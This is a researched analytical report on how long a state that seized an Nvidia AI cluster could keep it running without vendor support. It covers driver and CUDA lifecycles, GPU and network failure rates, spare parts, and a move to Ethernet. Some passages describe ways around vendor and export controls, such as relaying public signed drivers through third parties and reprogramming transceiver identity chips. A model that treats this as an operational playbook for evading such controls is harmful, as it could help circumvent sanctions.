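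The operating system may need to stay frozen too. NVIDIA's February notes describe a version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 in which a missing module stopped Fabric Manager, the program that sets up NVLink switches, from starting. An older version of the operating system worked. A routine Linux update could therefore break a working server, and without NVIDIA's help, the staff would have to test every update on a few machines first.

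### When new AI software would stop running

A frozen driver would keep running old programs but would eventually fail to run some new ones. Each version of the CUDA Toolkit, which programmers use to build software for Nvidia GPUs, needs a minimum driver version, according to Nvidia. Programs built with an older toolkit continue to run on newer drivers.

Nvidia maintains an ordinary production branch of its driver for one year and a long-term branch for three, according to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*. New-feature branches, for early users, have no fixed support period. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists these branches:

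| Driver branch | Type | End of support | Newest major version of CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 | 12 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 | 13 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | 13 |
| R610 | New-feature | August 2026 | 13 |

A cluster loses Nvidia's fixes at the cut-off, even if the table lists a later end-of-support date. But those dates give a rough idea of how long other customers will use the same driver, and framework developers have a reason to support it while they do. If the reference cluster used R580 and the cut-off came at the end of 2026, the branch would reach the end of its support about 18 months later.

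Serious trouble would probably start with the next major version of CUDA. CUDA 12 appeared at the end of 2022 and CUDA 13 in the middle of 2025, so a similar gap would put CUDA 14 around the start of 2028. Framework developers usually keep supporting the previous version for a while. In the forum thread *Clarification on legacy CUDA Toolkit EOL/EOS policy?*, Nvidia's support staff told one customer that CUDA 12 and 13 were both still current. A cluster frozen on R580 might therefore become unable to run new framework versions in 2028 or 2029. This is a rough estimate from a single interval.

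Even then the cluster could go on training and running models. Its staff could still write new programs with the CUDA compiler they already had. They could rebuild open-source frameworks for the old version of CUDA and copy in individual improvements. Nvidia's forward compatibility package, an add-on that lets newer CUDA programs run on older drivers, might give them more time if the host state could get it. All of this takes skilled programmers, and the work would grow each year as new code relied more on features that the old CUDA lacks.

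### How long Nvidia supports a GPU generation

Nvidia supports a GPU generation for much longer than it supports a driver branch. CUDA 13 can no longer build programs for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, but programs built with earlier toolkits still run on them, according to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*. Nvidia will support R580, the last driver branch for those generations, until mid-2028. Maxwell dates from 2014, Pascal from 2016 and Volta from 2017, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, so they will have had about 14, 12 and 11 years of driver support.

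If Nvidia supported Blackwell for as long as it supported Volta, it would still be releasing drivers for it in the mid-2030s. Outsiders can't be sure of this, because AI chips now change faster than they did when Volta was new. But the precedent suggests that new public drivers would keep working on a seized cluster's GPUs for a long time, if the host state could get them.

### Replacement parts with different firmware

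Spare parts for a frozen cluster must be compatible with its software as well as its hardware. The kernel modules, GSP-RM and CUDA driver must all come from the same release, and NVIDIA's release notes list Fabric Manager under the same version number. A technician who reinstalls a server has to install the whole matching set.

A GPU's VBIOS can also be too old for the driver. Nvidia's February 2026 driver fails to start on some Hopper GPUs whose VBIOS is older than a certain version. A cluster that stayed on an earlier driver might never have this problem. But if the host state upgraded the driver, or bought used GPUs with an old VBIOS for servers on the new driver, those GPUs would not work until someone updated their VBIOS. The new VBIOS needs Nvidia's signature, so the host state would have to find a signed copy.

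Newer GPUs can also be a problem. CUDA 12.8 was the first toolkit to fully support Blackwell, according to NVIDIA, so a cluster frozen on an older version could not simply add Blackwell servers. A Blackwell cluster that later obtained next-generation GPUs would have the same problem. Parts taken from other machines in the same cluster would usually match, because the operator had been updating the machines together.

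### Downloading newer drivers

After the cut-off, Nvidia would continue to publish drivers for everyone else, and its data-center drivers are on public download pages. Nvidia could block connections from the host state, but someone in another country could download the file and send it on. The package includes signed firmware, which the FSP would accept because the documented signature check does not involve the customer's identity. Nvidia could require users to log in, but that would inconvenience its ordinary customers and wouldn't stop one of them from sharing a copy.

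The closest evidence, though indirect, comes from China. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, and the US barred further sales of both to China in October 2023. Nvidia still listed both as supported in its February 2026 driver, along with KylinOS, a Chinese operating system. Its download pages also cover the H20, another chip made for China. The ban on new sales therefore did not end driver releases for chips already in the country.

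The comparison is limited because Chinese companies bought their A800s and H800s lawfully and Nvidia still wanted China as a market, whereas a host state would have seized its GPUs. Smuggled H100s would be a better test. They use the same driver as every other H100, and nothing in the release notes suggests that the driver can detect which ones were smuggled. Chinese firms that repair restricted GPUs would also have little business if their customers couldn't get a working driver. But neither point shows which driver versions those customers install or how often an update fails.

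Public drivers include GSP-RM, but new VBIOS and server-board firmware often comes through the server maker or a support account. The host state would have to get those files from a cooperative customer elsewhere, so it might do better to update only the driver and leave the other firmware alone while the hardware worked.

The host state might also distrust the updates it downloaded. CUDA and GSP-RM are closed source, so it could not easily confirm that an update contained nothing meant to disable its GPUs. It could test a new version on a few isolated servers for some weeks while the rest kept the old one. That would catch most ordinary bugs but might miss code written to act later.

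## How often do GPUs and servers break for good?

Probably between 1 and 9 percent of a cluster's GPUs would fail permanently each year, and 3 percent is a reasonable middle guess. The range is wide because few operators have published how many of their GPUs fail permanently, which would matter more to a host state than temporary failures. Operators mostly publish how often faulty hardware interrupts their work, and most of those interruptions end with a restart.

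### Errors, repairs and dead GPUs

When a GPU stops responding in the middle of a job, staff can often get it working again by resetting it or restarting the server. This loses computing time but uses no parts. In other cases something near the GPU has failed, such as a memory module or a power supply, and a technician can replace that part if the site has a spare. If the GPU itself has a fault that a reset can't fix, the site needs a new GPU module. The annual failure rate of GPUs, meaning the expected number of permanent failures per GPU per year, should include only this last kind of failure.

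Published counts of "failures" often mix faults of very different severity. Huawei, for example, grades faults in its AI chips on six levels, according to *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The mildest faults need no action, while the most severe cause the software to isolate the chip completely. Counting faults at every level gives a far higher number than counting only the most severe.

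Failure rates that mix permanent GPU failures with other kinds can be misleading. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that reported one failure every 7.9 hours on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or one per about 8,100 hours of GPU operation. A year has 8,760 hours, so if each failure meant a dead GPU, the operator would have to replace more GPUs each year than the cluster contains. Nearly all of those failures must have been temporary or come from something other than a GPU.

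Passing memory errors can become permanent. Data-center GPUs since the A100 have spare rows of memory. When a row goes bad, the GPU switches to a spare and carries on after staff reset it. But each GPU has at most 512 spares, and one that can no longer find a spare keeps producing errors until someone replaces the whole module.

### Replacements on Delta

Delta, an American research supercomputer, is one of the few systems with public counts of both errors and replacements. The records cover 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, about 11.7 million GPU-hours in all. They list 14,821 serious errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. In that time, staff replaced four A100s that no longer started and two H100s with memory faults that spare memory rows could not fix. There were nearly 2,800 serious errors for every GPU replaced.

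The A100s ran for about 1,100 GPU-years (448 GPUs for 895 days), so four replacements give an annual failure rate of 0.4 percent. The H100s ran for about 243 GPU-years, and two replacements give 0.8 percent. These are the lowest and most direct rates in the data, but they come from only six replacements. With just two replacements, the true H100 rate could be from about 0.1 to 3 percent.

Delta's hardware was probably also under less strain than an AI company's cluster would be. About three quarters of its jobs used a single GPU, and many had nothing to do with AI. Its H100s sit in modules that pair each GPU with a CPU, while the reference cluster uses eight-GPU boards. And 146 days is too short to see any effect of age.

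The H100s did have more uncorrectable memory errors, about one per GPU every 10 years compared with one every 32 years for the A100s. This is partly because an H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. The GPU repaired or contained the damage in 92 percent of cases. A Blackwell GPU has even more memory, so memory faults might make up a larger share of its permanent failures.

Delta's servers were available more than 99 percent of the time, but that figure is a poor guide to permanent losses because it depends mostly on how long staff take to restart a server. In a simulation based on Delta's records, a month-long job on all 608 H100s needed about 5 percent more GPUs as a reserve, or 2 percent when recovery took five minutes instead of 2.2 hours. This reserve is also a poor guide to permanent losses, because it covers servers that return to service after a few hours.

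Comparable failure counts don't seem to be public for Blackwell, the GPU generation most likely to be in a seized Gulf cluster. Manufacturers rarely disclose failure data, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, so Blackwell's failure rate has to be estimated from older GPUs.

### Server crashes at IBM

About 2 percent of the servers in Vela, the cluster on which IBM trains its own AI models, crashed each month over two years, and at worst 5 percent did, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). The main cause was failure of the eight-GPU board, and NVLink faults were less common. Both kinds of failure meant removing the server from the cluster, usually for the vendor to repair or replace. Failed memory modules also crashed servers, but IBM's staff could swap those themselves.

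Two percent a month is 24 crashes a year for every 100 servers. Those servers hold 800 GPUs, so if every crash left exactly one GPU dead, 3 percent of GPUs would fail each year. This is a rough estimate because some crashes came from memory modules or other non-GPU parts of the board, and IBM's 2 percent excludes GPUs that failed without crashing the server.

The most frequent problem on Vela was much less serious. The link between a GPU and the rest of its server would sometimes drop to a fraction of its normal speed, and a reset fixed this at least 95 percent of the time. IBM relied on resets without knowing the cause, and a site without vendor support could do the same.

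Failed parts can also slow a server down without stopping it. In one incident, a training job on 768 GPUs dropped to about a third of its normal speed. IBM's staff searched all 96 servers and found one with a faulty power card, which had cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150 to protect them. Once they removed that server, the job would have run normally with a spare in its place. A host state would need monitoring and staff good enough to find such a server, or a single bad power card could waste most of a large job's computing power.

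IBM kept about 10 percent of its servers in reserve so that it could always restart a job at full size, and it refilled the reserve with repaired and new machines. Without refills, if 2 percent of servers crashed each month and none returned, the reserve would run out in five months. It would last longer at a site with some spare memory modules, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how much a reserve of this size depends on the vendor.

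### Where the 9 percent figure comes from

The most quoted failure rate for AI GPUs is 9 percent a year. It derives from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. Meta published the data in 2024. During a 54-day stretch the job had 419 unplanned interruptions, of which Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to HBM. The calculation is short:

- 16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 365 = 2,424 GPU-years
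- (148 + 72) ÷ 2,424 = 0.091, or about 9 percent a year

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, published this rate and extended it to about 27 percent over three years. (That is three times 9. If nobody replaced the dead GPUs, there would be fewer left to fail each year and the loss would be 25 percent.)

The arithmetic is right, but the result is a rate of interruptions, not permanent failures. When a GPU had a memory error, the job stopped and Meta restarted it from a checkpoint. The GPU might have worked again after a reset. A GPU with an intermittent fault could also be counted several times before anyone removed it. Meta did not report how many of the 220 interruptions led to a GPU replacement. On Delta, only a tiny fraction of serious errors did.

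The rate also depends heavily on which interruptions are counted. Counting only the 148 that Meta attributed to faulty GPUs gives 6 percent a year. Adding Meta's smaller GPU categories, such as errors in the GPU System Processor, gives 11 percent. Epoch AI used all 419 interruptions and concluded that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, which is more than 17 percent a year. But 54 of the 419 were software bugs and 35 were network faults. Including them hardly matters for Epoch AI's purpose, which was to find out whether interruptions would limit the size of training runs, but it would be a bad mistake to order spare GPUs based on that rate.

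The 9 percent figure could be too low for some clusters. New hardware tends to fail more often in its first months because of manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes, and Epoch AI treats Meta's cluster as already past that period. A host state that seized a cluster soon after it opened might face these early failures without warranty coverage. The 54 days of data also don't show how often H100s fail in their fifth year. Still, if most of the 220 interruptions were temporary, as seems likely, 9 percent is a high estimate for H100s in normal service.

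### Seven years of Titan

The best evidence on long-run GPU survival comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed how long those GPUs lasted. It covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, about 40 times as many as Meta's run.

Two errors could lead Titan's staff to replace a GPU, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a double-bit error, the GPU detected two wrong bits in its memory but could not correct them. In an off-the-bus error, the server lost contact with the GPU. The cleaned data in *SSH-Net* (2026) cover 19,319 GPUs, of which 3,093 had a double-bit error as their first failure and 1,127 went off the bus. About 22 percent of the GPUs therefore had one of these failures over Titan's whole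 life.

Divided by 100,000 GPU-years, those 4,220 failures come to about 4 percent a year. The true rate of these errors may be a little higher if the cleaning also removed a lot of operating time. The rate of permanent failures may be lower, because some GPUs that went off the bus may have had only a loose connection, which a technician can fix by reseating the part. Titan is reasonable evidence for a rate of very roughly 4 percent.

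Heat shortened the GPUs' lives considerably. Each cabinet had three stacked cages cooled by air from below, and GPUs in the top cage failed sooner than those in the bottom one. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, software engineer Sean Goedecke cites the survival figures for the bottom cage, where over 95 percent of GPUs lasted three years. Over 90 percent lasted six years in that cage's coolest positions, and over 60 percent in its warmest. Annual losses were therefore under 2 percent in the coolest positions and up to 8 percent in the warmest.

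Failures in the warm positions also suggest that GPUs wear out. If the survival rate there was anywhere near the cage's 95 percent at three years, a few percent of the GPUs failed in the first half of the machine's life and perhaps a third in the second half. A constant annual rate would then overstate early failures and understate later ones.

The mean life of 2.8 years sometimes quoted for Titan's GPUs is most likely the average age of only the GPUs that failed, leaving out the larger number that were still working when Titan shut down. It can't be the average time a GPU took to fail, because 100,000 GPU-years would then have produced about 36,000 failures, over eight times the number in the data, and only about a third of GPUs would have survived three years. Titan ran for about six years, so if failures were spread evenly over that time, the failed GPUs would have lasted about three years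 on average, however few they were. An average of 2.8 years for the failed GPUs would therefore be compatible with 95 percent survival in the best positions.

Titan's GPUs also had shared defects, which an annual failure rate doesn't show. Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyzes only the older batch of GPUs, to avoid large biases from differences between batches. A defect shared by thousands of GPUs is much worse for an isolated cluster than the same number of random failures. Without the vendor, the host state probably couldn't diagnose the defect, redesign the part or make replacements, and its spare parts might have the same defect.

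### "Three years at most"

Some commentators claim that AI GPUs last only one to three years. If this were true, most of a seized cluster's GPUs would fail within three years, whatever the host state did about software or staff.

The claim comes from an anonymous source. Shilov reported it in 2024 from a post by Tech Fund, an investor who also writes anonymously. The post quoted someone described as a principal architect for generative AI at Google's parent company, Alphabet, who expected GPUs under constant heavy use to last one or two years and said, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Shilov could not verify who the architect was, but he thought the claim had merit because modern data-center GPUs dissipate 700 watts or more, which puts real stress on the chip.

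Goedecke suspects that the quote came from Tegus, which pays industry insiders for interviews with investors. Paid interviewees have an incentive to sound confident. The quote is also worded like a guess, whereas an engineer who knew how many GPUs Google had retired could have given the number.

Goedecke's evidence on the other side is of mixed quality:

- In February 2026 the head of Amazon Web Services said that the company had never retired an A100 server, though the oldest A100s were by then more than five years old. But a server can stay in service while technicians replace the GPUs inside it, so the statement does not give a failure rate.
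- Google has said that some of its own AI chips, called TPUs, were still running at full use after eight years. These are not Nvidia GPUs, and Google did not say how many of the original chips had died by then.
- Summit, the successor to Titan, used more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory ever bought a second set.
- A commenter on the forum Hacker News claimed that an academic cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. That would be under 4 percent a year, but the source is as anonymous as the Google architect.

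None of these is as good as the Titan data, where most GPUs lasted years past the supposed limit. Taken literally, the three-year claim is almost certainly wrong, but a weaker version could still be right. Titan's GPUs used much less power than an H100 and ran scientific simulations, and AI work at full load might wear out GPUs faster. The oldest H100s are only about four years old, so nobody outside the largest cloud companies could have much evidence on this yet. Meta's data can't settle it either, because a 54-day run can't show whether GPUs wear out in their third year.

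Companies often replace GPUs after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Oak Ridge replaced its Titan supercomputer with a better machine while most of Titan still worked. A host state that couldn't buy newer GPUs would not have this reason to switch off its old ones.

### Low, middle and high rates

For the reference cluster of 32,000 GPUs in 4,000 servers, the evidence supports three cases. "Other parts" means all non-GPU components that can put a server out of service until someone replaces them, including memory modules, power supplies, network cards and boards.

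| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that die, per 100 a year | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Dead GPUs in the first year | 320 | 960 | 2,880 |
| GPUs still working after 3 years | 97% | 91% | 75% |
| GPUs still working after 5 years | 95% | 86% | 62% |
| Failures of other parts, per 100 servers a year | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| Failures of other parts in the first year | 120 | 280 | 960 |

The survival rows assume that no replacements arrive. They count individual GPUs, so the loss is larger for work that needs complete groups.

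For GPUs, the low rate of 1 percent is slightly above the replacement rates on Delta, to allow for heavier use. The middle rate of 3 percent comes from Vela's crashes. Titan's rate was close to it, at 4 percent, even though that includes poorly cooled positions and defective batches. The high rate of 9 percent is what Meta's cluster would have lost if every GPU and memory interruption had broken a GPU for good. That is unlikely to have happened there, but the rate is a fair allowance for GPUs that run hot, come from a bad batch or are old. The warmest positions in Titan's bottom cage lost GPUs at almost that rate.

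The evidence on parts other than GPUs is weaker. Meta's run used 2,048 servers for 54 days, or about 303 server-years, and 21 interruptions came from network cards, drives, power supplies, processors, memory and other such parts. This gives the middle rate of 7 per 100 servers a year. The low rate of 3 assumes that a reset fixed more than half of these interruptions, which is a guess. The high rate of 24 is Vela's entire crash rate, which assumes that no crash came from a GPU. This is less extreme than it looks, because Meta had another 32 interruptions for unplanned server maintenance, and if each involved a failed part, its rate would rise to 17.

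As a check, we can add up the rates for a whole server and compare them with Vela's crashes. In the middle case, eight GPUs at 3 percent each plus other parts at 7 percent give about 31 permanent failures a year per 100 servers. Vela averaged 24 crashes on the same basis, plus an unknown number of failures without a crash, so the middle case seems about right or slightly pessimistic. The high case gives 96, which is four times Vela's average and well above its worst month. A cluster in normal service would be unlikely to fail that often for years.

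But a seized cluster would not be in normal service, so its rates could be higher or lower. Without the vendor's diagnostic help, the staff might write off GPUs that only needed new firmware or a proper reset. They might also keep GPUs that a vendor would replace under warranty. A paying customer would not accept a GPU with no spare memory rows left, but it may run small inference jobs for months between errors.

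The host state could probably slow the losses by keeping the halls cool and limiting the power of each GPU. Titan's record is good evidence that cooling matters. The benefit of power limits is less certain, since nobody has published how much longer an H100 or a Blackwell GPU lasts at lower power. A deep cut would also make the cluster much slower. The GPUs in IBM's faulty server ran at less than 40 percent of their normal power and worked about three times more slowly.

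## Would the network fail before the GPUs?

The network would probably not fail before the GPUs. Network links might fail about as often as GPUs, but many of the faults would be in optical transceivers, which a technician can swap in seconds and which many companies make, including several in China. A well-wired network also has many routes between two servers, so it can lose some links without slowing down much. Network cards and InfiniBand switches would be harder to replace, because Nvidia makes nearly all InfiniBand equipment.

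### From one GPU to another

Data leaving a GPU for another server first goes to a network card, and in large AI clusters each GPU usually has its own. The card sends the data over a cable to a leaf switch, which serves a group of nearby cards. If the receiving card is on a different leaf switch, the data goes through a spine switch, which connects the leaf switches, and then through that second leaf switch to the card. Short cables may be copper, while longer ones are fiber with a transceiver at each end.

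The number of switches depends on the wiring. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs that use the same Ethernet switch. In the conventional design, the switch has 64 ports that each run at 800 gigabits per second, fast enough for one GPU's network card. A leaf switch uses 32 ports for network cards and 32 for the layer above. Two layers of these switches can connect only 2,048 GPUs, so the reference cluster would need three layers.

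In the multi-plane design, each card splits its connection into four or eight slower ones, each leading to a separate network called a plane. Each switch then has 256 or 512 slower ports instead of 64, so two layers of switches are enough for 32,000 GPUs. The table applies both designs to the reference cluster, assuming one card per GPU, full speed between any two GPUs and fiber on every link.

| Part | Conventional, three layers | Multi-plane, two layers |
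|---|---|---|
| Network cards | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Leaf switches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switches above the leaves | 1,500 | 500 |
| Links, counted at 800 gigabits per second | 96,000 | 64,000 |
| Transceivers | 192,000 | 128,000 |

The real number of transceivers would be lower if some links were copper or if one module served several cables.

### How many links and switches fail

The most useful field data come from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, which reported in 2024 that 0.057 percent of the links between cards and leaf switches failed each month, as did 0.051 percent of leaf switches. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites the link figure. At these rates, about 18 of the reference cluster's 32,000 card links would fail each month, or 220 a year, and one of its 1,000 leaf switches would fail every two months. If switches in the upper layers failed equally often, the cluster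 would lose 9 to 15 switches a year in total.

Google's figure for link failures is about twice Alibaba's 0.7 percent a year. Ryohei Urata, who works on Google's optical hardware, said in October 2025 that a failure rate of 0.004 percent a day would mean about 40 failures a day across a million links, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). That daily rate is equivalent to 1.5 percent a year. Urata may have chosen a round number to illustrate the problem, so his figure is weaker evidence than Alibaba's count.

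If the two rates held for every link in the cluster, there would be 440 to 930 link failures a year in the multi-plane design and 660 to 1,400 in the conventional one. The middle estimate for GPUs was 960 permanent failures in the first year. The counts are similar, but the cluster loses the computing power of each dead GPU, while a technician can often fix a link by cleaning a connector or changing a module. Neither company's figure shows how many of the failed links needed a new part.

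Network faults also cause a minority of the failures that interrupt training. They account for 15.8 percent at Alibaba and 8.3 percent in Microsoft Azure's InfiniBand clusters, according to *SHIFT* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The share in Meta's Llama run was also about 8 percent. At Alibaba, network cards cause 9.1 percent of failures and optics cause 6.7 percent. A host state would be better off if more of these faults were in the optics, which are much easier to replace than network cards.

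### Links that drop and come back

A link flaps when it repeatedly drops and recovers. A dirty connector, a loose connection or electrical noise may cause flapping, according to a Cisco executive interviewed in Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics*. Borrill reproduces an industry slide from November 2025 with assumed rates of one flap per transceiver every 300,000 hours and one permanent failure every 10 million hours. At those rates, the reference cluster's 128,000 transceivers would have about ten flaps a day and 110 permanent failures a year.

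The slide's flap rate is plausible, but its rate of permanent failures looks too low. Links at Alibaba and Google fail four to eight times as often as that, though some of those links may have recovered after cleaning. Borrill did not check the slide's numbers and was still trying to confirm which organization produced them.

*MCCL* (2026) repeats a much higher estimate of link failures, in which each link fails once in five years on average, so that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first training failure within half an hour. That assumption means 20 percent of links fail each year, about 30 times Alibaba's rate, so it would be a poor basis for ordering spare parts.

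*MCCL* also describes links that keep working at reduced speed. They can slow a training job for thousands of steps, and staff may not notice because nothing has visibly broken. OpenAI and Microsoft find bad links with a program on every server that sends test messages to a leaf switch and back, then to a spine switch and back. If the first test succeeds and the second fails, the fault lies between the leaf and the spine. The host state's engineers could write a similar program, although OpenAI's depends on a routing method that lets the sender choose each message's exact path.

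The host state could also avoid some failures through ordinary care. Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* reports that heat makes transceivers fail more often and that frequently turning equipment on and off wears them out faster. Cisco sells transceivers, but its advice takes little effort to follow. If the cluster stood idle for long periods, the state would probably do better to leave the network on. Technicians would also need to make repairs carefully, because replacing one cable can disturb the links beside it.

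Builders of new clusters install huge numbers of fragile optical cables in a short time, and dust from the construction site gets into the connectors. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* that a noticeable share of the cables malfunction and that operators disable the bad links to protect the rest. A government that took over a half-finished cluster would inherit those disabled links and have to clean and test them without the installers.

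### Why one link can stop a training job

During training, network cards write data directly into the memory of other servers. If a card gets no confirmation that its data arrived, it sends the data again. After a set number of attempts, it reports an error and closes the connection. The training software then usually stops the whole job, and staff restart it from a checkpoint, using a spare server.

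Inference is far less sensitive to network failures than training. If a model fits in one server, its GPUs communicate over NVLink and barely use the cluster network. Users' requests normally arrive over a separate, slower network. Operators could therefore move a server with a broken cluster link permanently from training to inference. Models spread over several servers do need the cluster network, but a network fault would stop only the affected copy of the model.

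Extra wiring can keep a training job running through many faults. Several paths always connect the leaf and spine switches, so the network can move traffic to another path if one fails. The connection between a card and its leaf switch is more vulnerable, because a simple design has only one link there. Alibaba connects each card to two different leaf switches, according to Tom's Hardware, so the server stays connected if either link or either switch fails. This makes the wiring more complicated and gives technicians more chances to plug a cable into the wrong place.

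Multi-plane networks take this further. OpenAI and Microsoft use them with a protocol called MRC, in which each card spreads its data over more than a hundred paths. When a piece of data goes missing, the card stops using that path within tens of microseconds and resends the data on another. A card that loses one of its eight links keeps seven-eighths of its network speed.

Two events at OpenAI show how this works. In a training job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a leaf switch made four links flap for about a minute. The job slowed by about 25 percent, then returned to full speed without a restart. In a job on 75,000 GPUs, a switch in the upper layer stopped forwarding data. Throughput dipped briefly, the network cards moved traffic to other paths, and a reboot brought the switch back. MRC can't help when a network card's own transceiver flaps, because all of the card's links pass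 through it.

A network like this would suit a host state that had lost its foreign engineers. OpenAI and Microsoft designed it so that very small teams could run it, and they treat flapping links between switches as low-priority repairs. Stargate UAE may well use MRC, since OpenAI is due to operate it, but this is a guess. Adding MRC later to a cluster with single links would be hard, because the staff would have to rewire the network and would need network-card firmware that supports the protocol.

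An isolated cluster could also tolerate a slow loss of links between switches. Khashab and colleagues found that when 10 percent of these links had failed on Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet network, data took only 7 percent longer to arrive. At Google's failure rate, a cluster that never repaired a link would take about seven years to lose that many. However, Nvidia was testing its own product, and the same engineers found that older Ethernet designs can lose a larger share of their speed than of their links.

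Nobody has a complete remedy for failed network cards. Lin and colleagues built SHIFT, which sends a broken card's traffic through another card in the same server. They proved that no such system can preserve every guarantee of the standard protocol, but Nvidia's most common method of moving training data doesn't need all of them. In their tests, training continued through card failures. Two GPUs then have to share one card, which slows their connections, so SHIFT is best used to keep training going until the next checkpoint. On a cluster with few spare cards, sharing for longer might still be better than losing the connection.

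### Replacing parts without Nvidia

Transceivers should be the easiest part to replace. Their size, connectors and signals follow industry standards, so transceivers from different makers can work in the same switch. Two of the largest makers, Innolight and Eoptolink, are Chinese, and neither would have to stop supplying a seized cluster because an American company did. The fastest transceivers are also becoming common. The market research firm TrendForce expected those running at 800 gigabits per second and above to rise from 19.5 percent of shipments in 2024 to over 60 percent by 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Google's High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%*.

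Washington would still have some influence over this supply, because many fast modules contain a signal-processing chip from Broadcom or Marvell, both American companies. But even at Google's failure rate, the multi-plane version of the reference cluster would need fewer than 5,000 replacement modules over five years, less than 4 percent of those already installed.

Vendor checks could be an obstacle to using other makers' transceivers. Each transceiver contains a memory chip that identifies its maker and model, and the switch reads it when someone plugs the module in. Some switch makers' software refuses modules they have not approved, or accepts them with a warning. Independent sellers get around this by programming the chip with an identity the switch accepts. Nvidia recommends its own tested modules, and it is unclear how much its newest InfiniBand switches restrict others. The host state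 could find out by testing a few modules from different makers before ordering thousands.

Network cards are harder to replace. AMD and Broadcom make fast Ethernet cards, and Araujo and colleagues ran MRC on both companies' cards as well as Nvidia's. But the AMD and Broadcom cards can't connect to an InfiniBand network, and many servers have nowhere to put them. In B300 servers, the kind Humain ordered, the network cards are usually part of the same board as the GPUs. If one card failed, the operator might have to replace the whole board or leave one GPU without its own network connection.

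InfiniBand switches are the hardest part of the network to replace. Nvidia bought Mellanox, the main maker, in 2020, and no other company sells a comparable range of compatible switches, so the host state would need used or diverted Nvidia equipment. It might manage for some years without any, since a reboot fixes many switch faults. Araujo and colleagues cite a study of 180,000 switches in which software bugs caused 17 percent of failures. If the leaf and spine switches were the same model, staff could also replace a dead leaf switch, which in the conventional design would cut off 32 GPUs, with a spine switch. Losing one of 500 spine switches would reduce capacity in the top layer by 0.2 percent.

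### Moving to Ethernet

If InfiniBand switches became too scarce, the host state could rebuild the network with Ethernet, which many companies supply. Performance would probably be good enough. OpenAI has trained its recent models over Ethernet, and Nvidia reports that its Spectrum-X Ethernet connects more than a million GPUs across its customers' clusters. Alibaba replaced Nvidia's networking with an Ethernet design that joins 15,000 GPUs.

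The existing network cards might not need replacing. Nvidia sells the ConnectX-8, the card in its Blackwell Ultra systems, for both InfiniBand and Ethernet, and on many versions an administrator can switch between the two by changing a setting. The host state would have to check its own cards, since some models may be locked to one network type.

The switches are the expensive part of converting to Ethernet. Nvidia's current InfiniBand switches can't run Ethernet, so converting the whole reference cluster would take 1,500 to 2,500 new ones. Western suppliers such as Arista and Cisco would probably refuse to sell them, but Huawei makes data-center switches with its own chips, and other manufacturers sell unbranded hardware that runs SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches. Alibaba Cloud had more than 100,000 network devices running SONiC-based software by early 2024, according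 to the SONiC Foundation (2024). SONiC has no license that a vendor could let expire, and a cluster on Ethernet would no longer need UFM.

The staff would also have to learn to run the new network. Ordinary Ethernet doesn't spread AI traffic evenly, and engineers have to adjust it carefully to avoid congestion. MRC and Spectrum-X reduce this work, but Spectrum-X needs both Nvidia switches and Nvidia cards. During the change, the cluster would be split between two separate networks, and a large training job could use only one of them.

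With only 9 to 15 switches failing each year, the host state would not need to convert the whole cluster at once. It could wait until its InfiniBand spares ran low, then convert one section and use the switches it removed as spares for the rest. A cluster used mainly for inference might never need to be converted.

### Optics built into the switch

Some new switches use co-packaged optics instead of separate transceivers. The parts that turn electrical signals into light sit beside the switch chip in the same package, which saves power because the electrical signal travels a much shorter distance. Nvidia and Broadcom are pursuing this design for the networks between servers, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026).

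These switches seem to fail less often. Meta found that co-packaged optics ran about five times as long between failures as ordinary modules, according to another of Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025) reports. By March 2026 Meta had tested a newer version for more than 50 million device-hours. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reported that it was still more reliable, though Meta wanted longer tests before settling on a failure rate. Broadcom (2025) advertised a million hours without a flap in Meta's tests. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the rate on the industry slide, ordinary modules would have flapped only about three times in a million hours.

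The problem with co-packaged optics for an isolated operator is repair. A technician can replace a plug-in module in seconds, but a fault in co-packaged optics can mean removing the whole switch and working inside it, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly*. One fault may also disable several ports. If each port on a 64-port switch had a 0.35 percent chance of failing in a year, about one switch in five would have a dead port within a year. The host state couldn't send a broken switch back to the maker, so it would have to live with the dead port or use up a spare switch.

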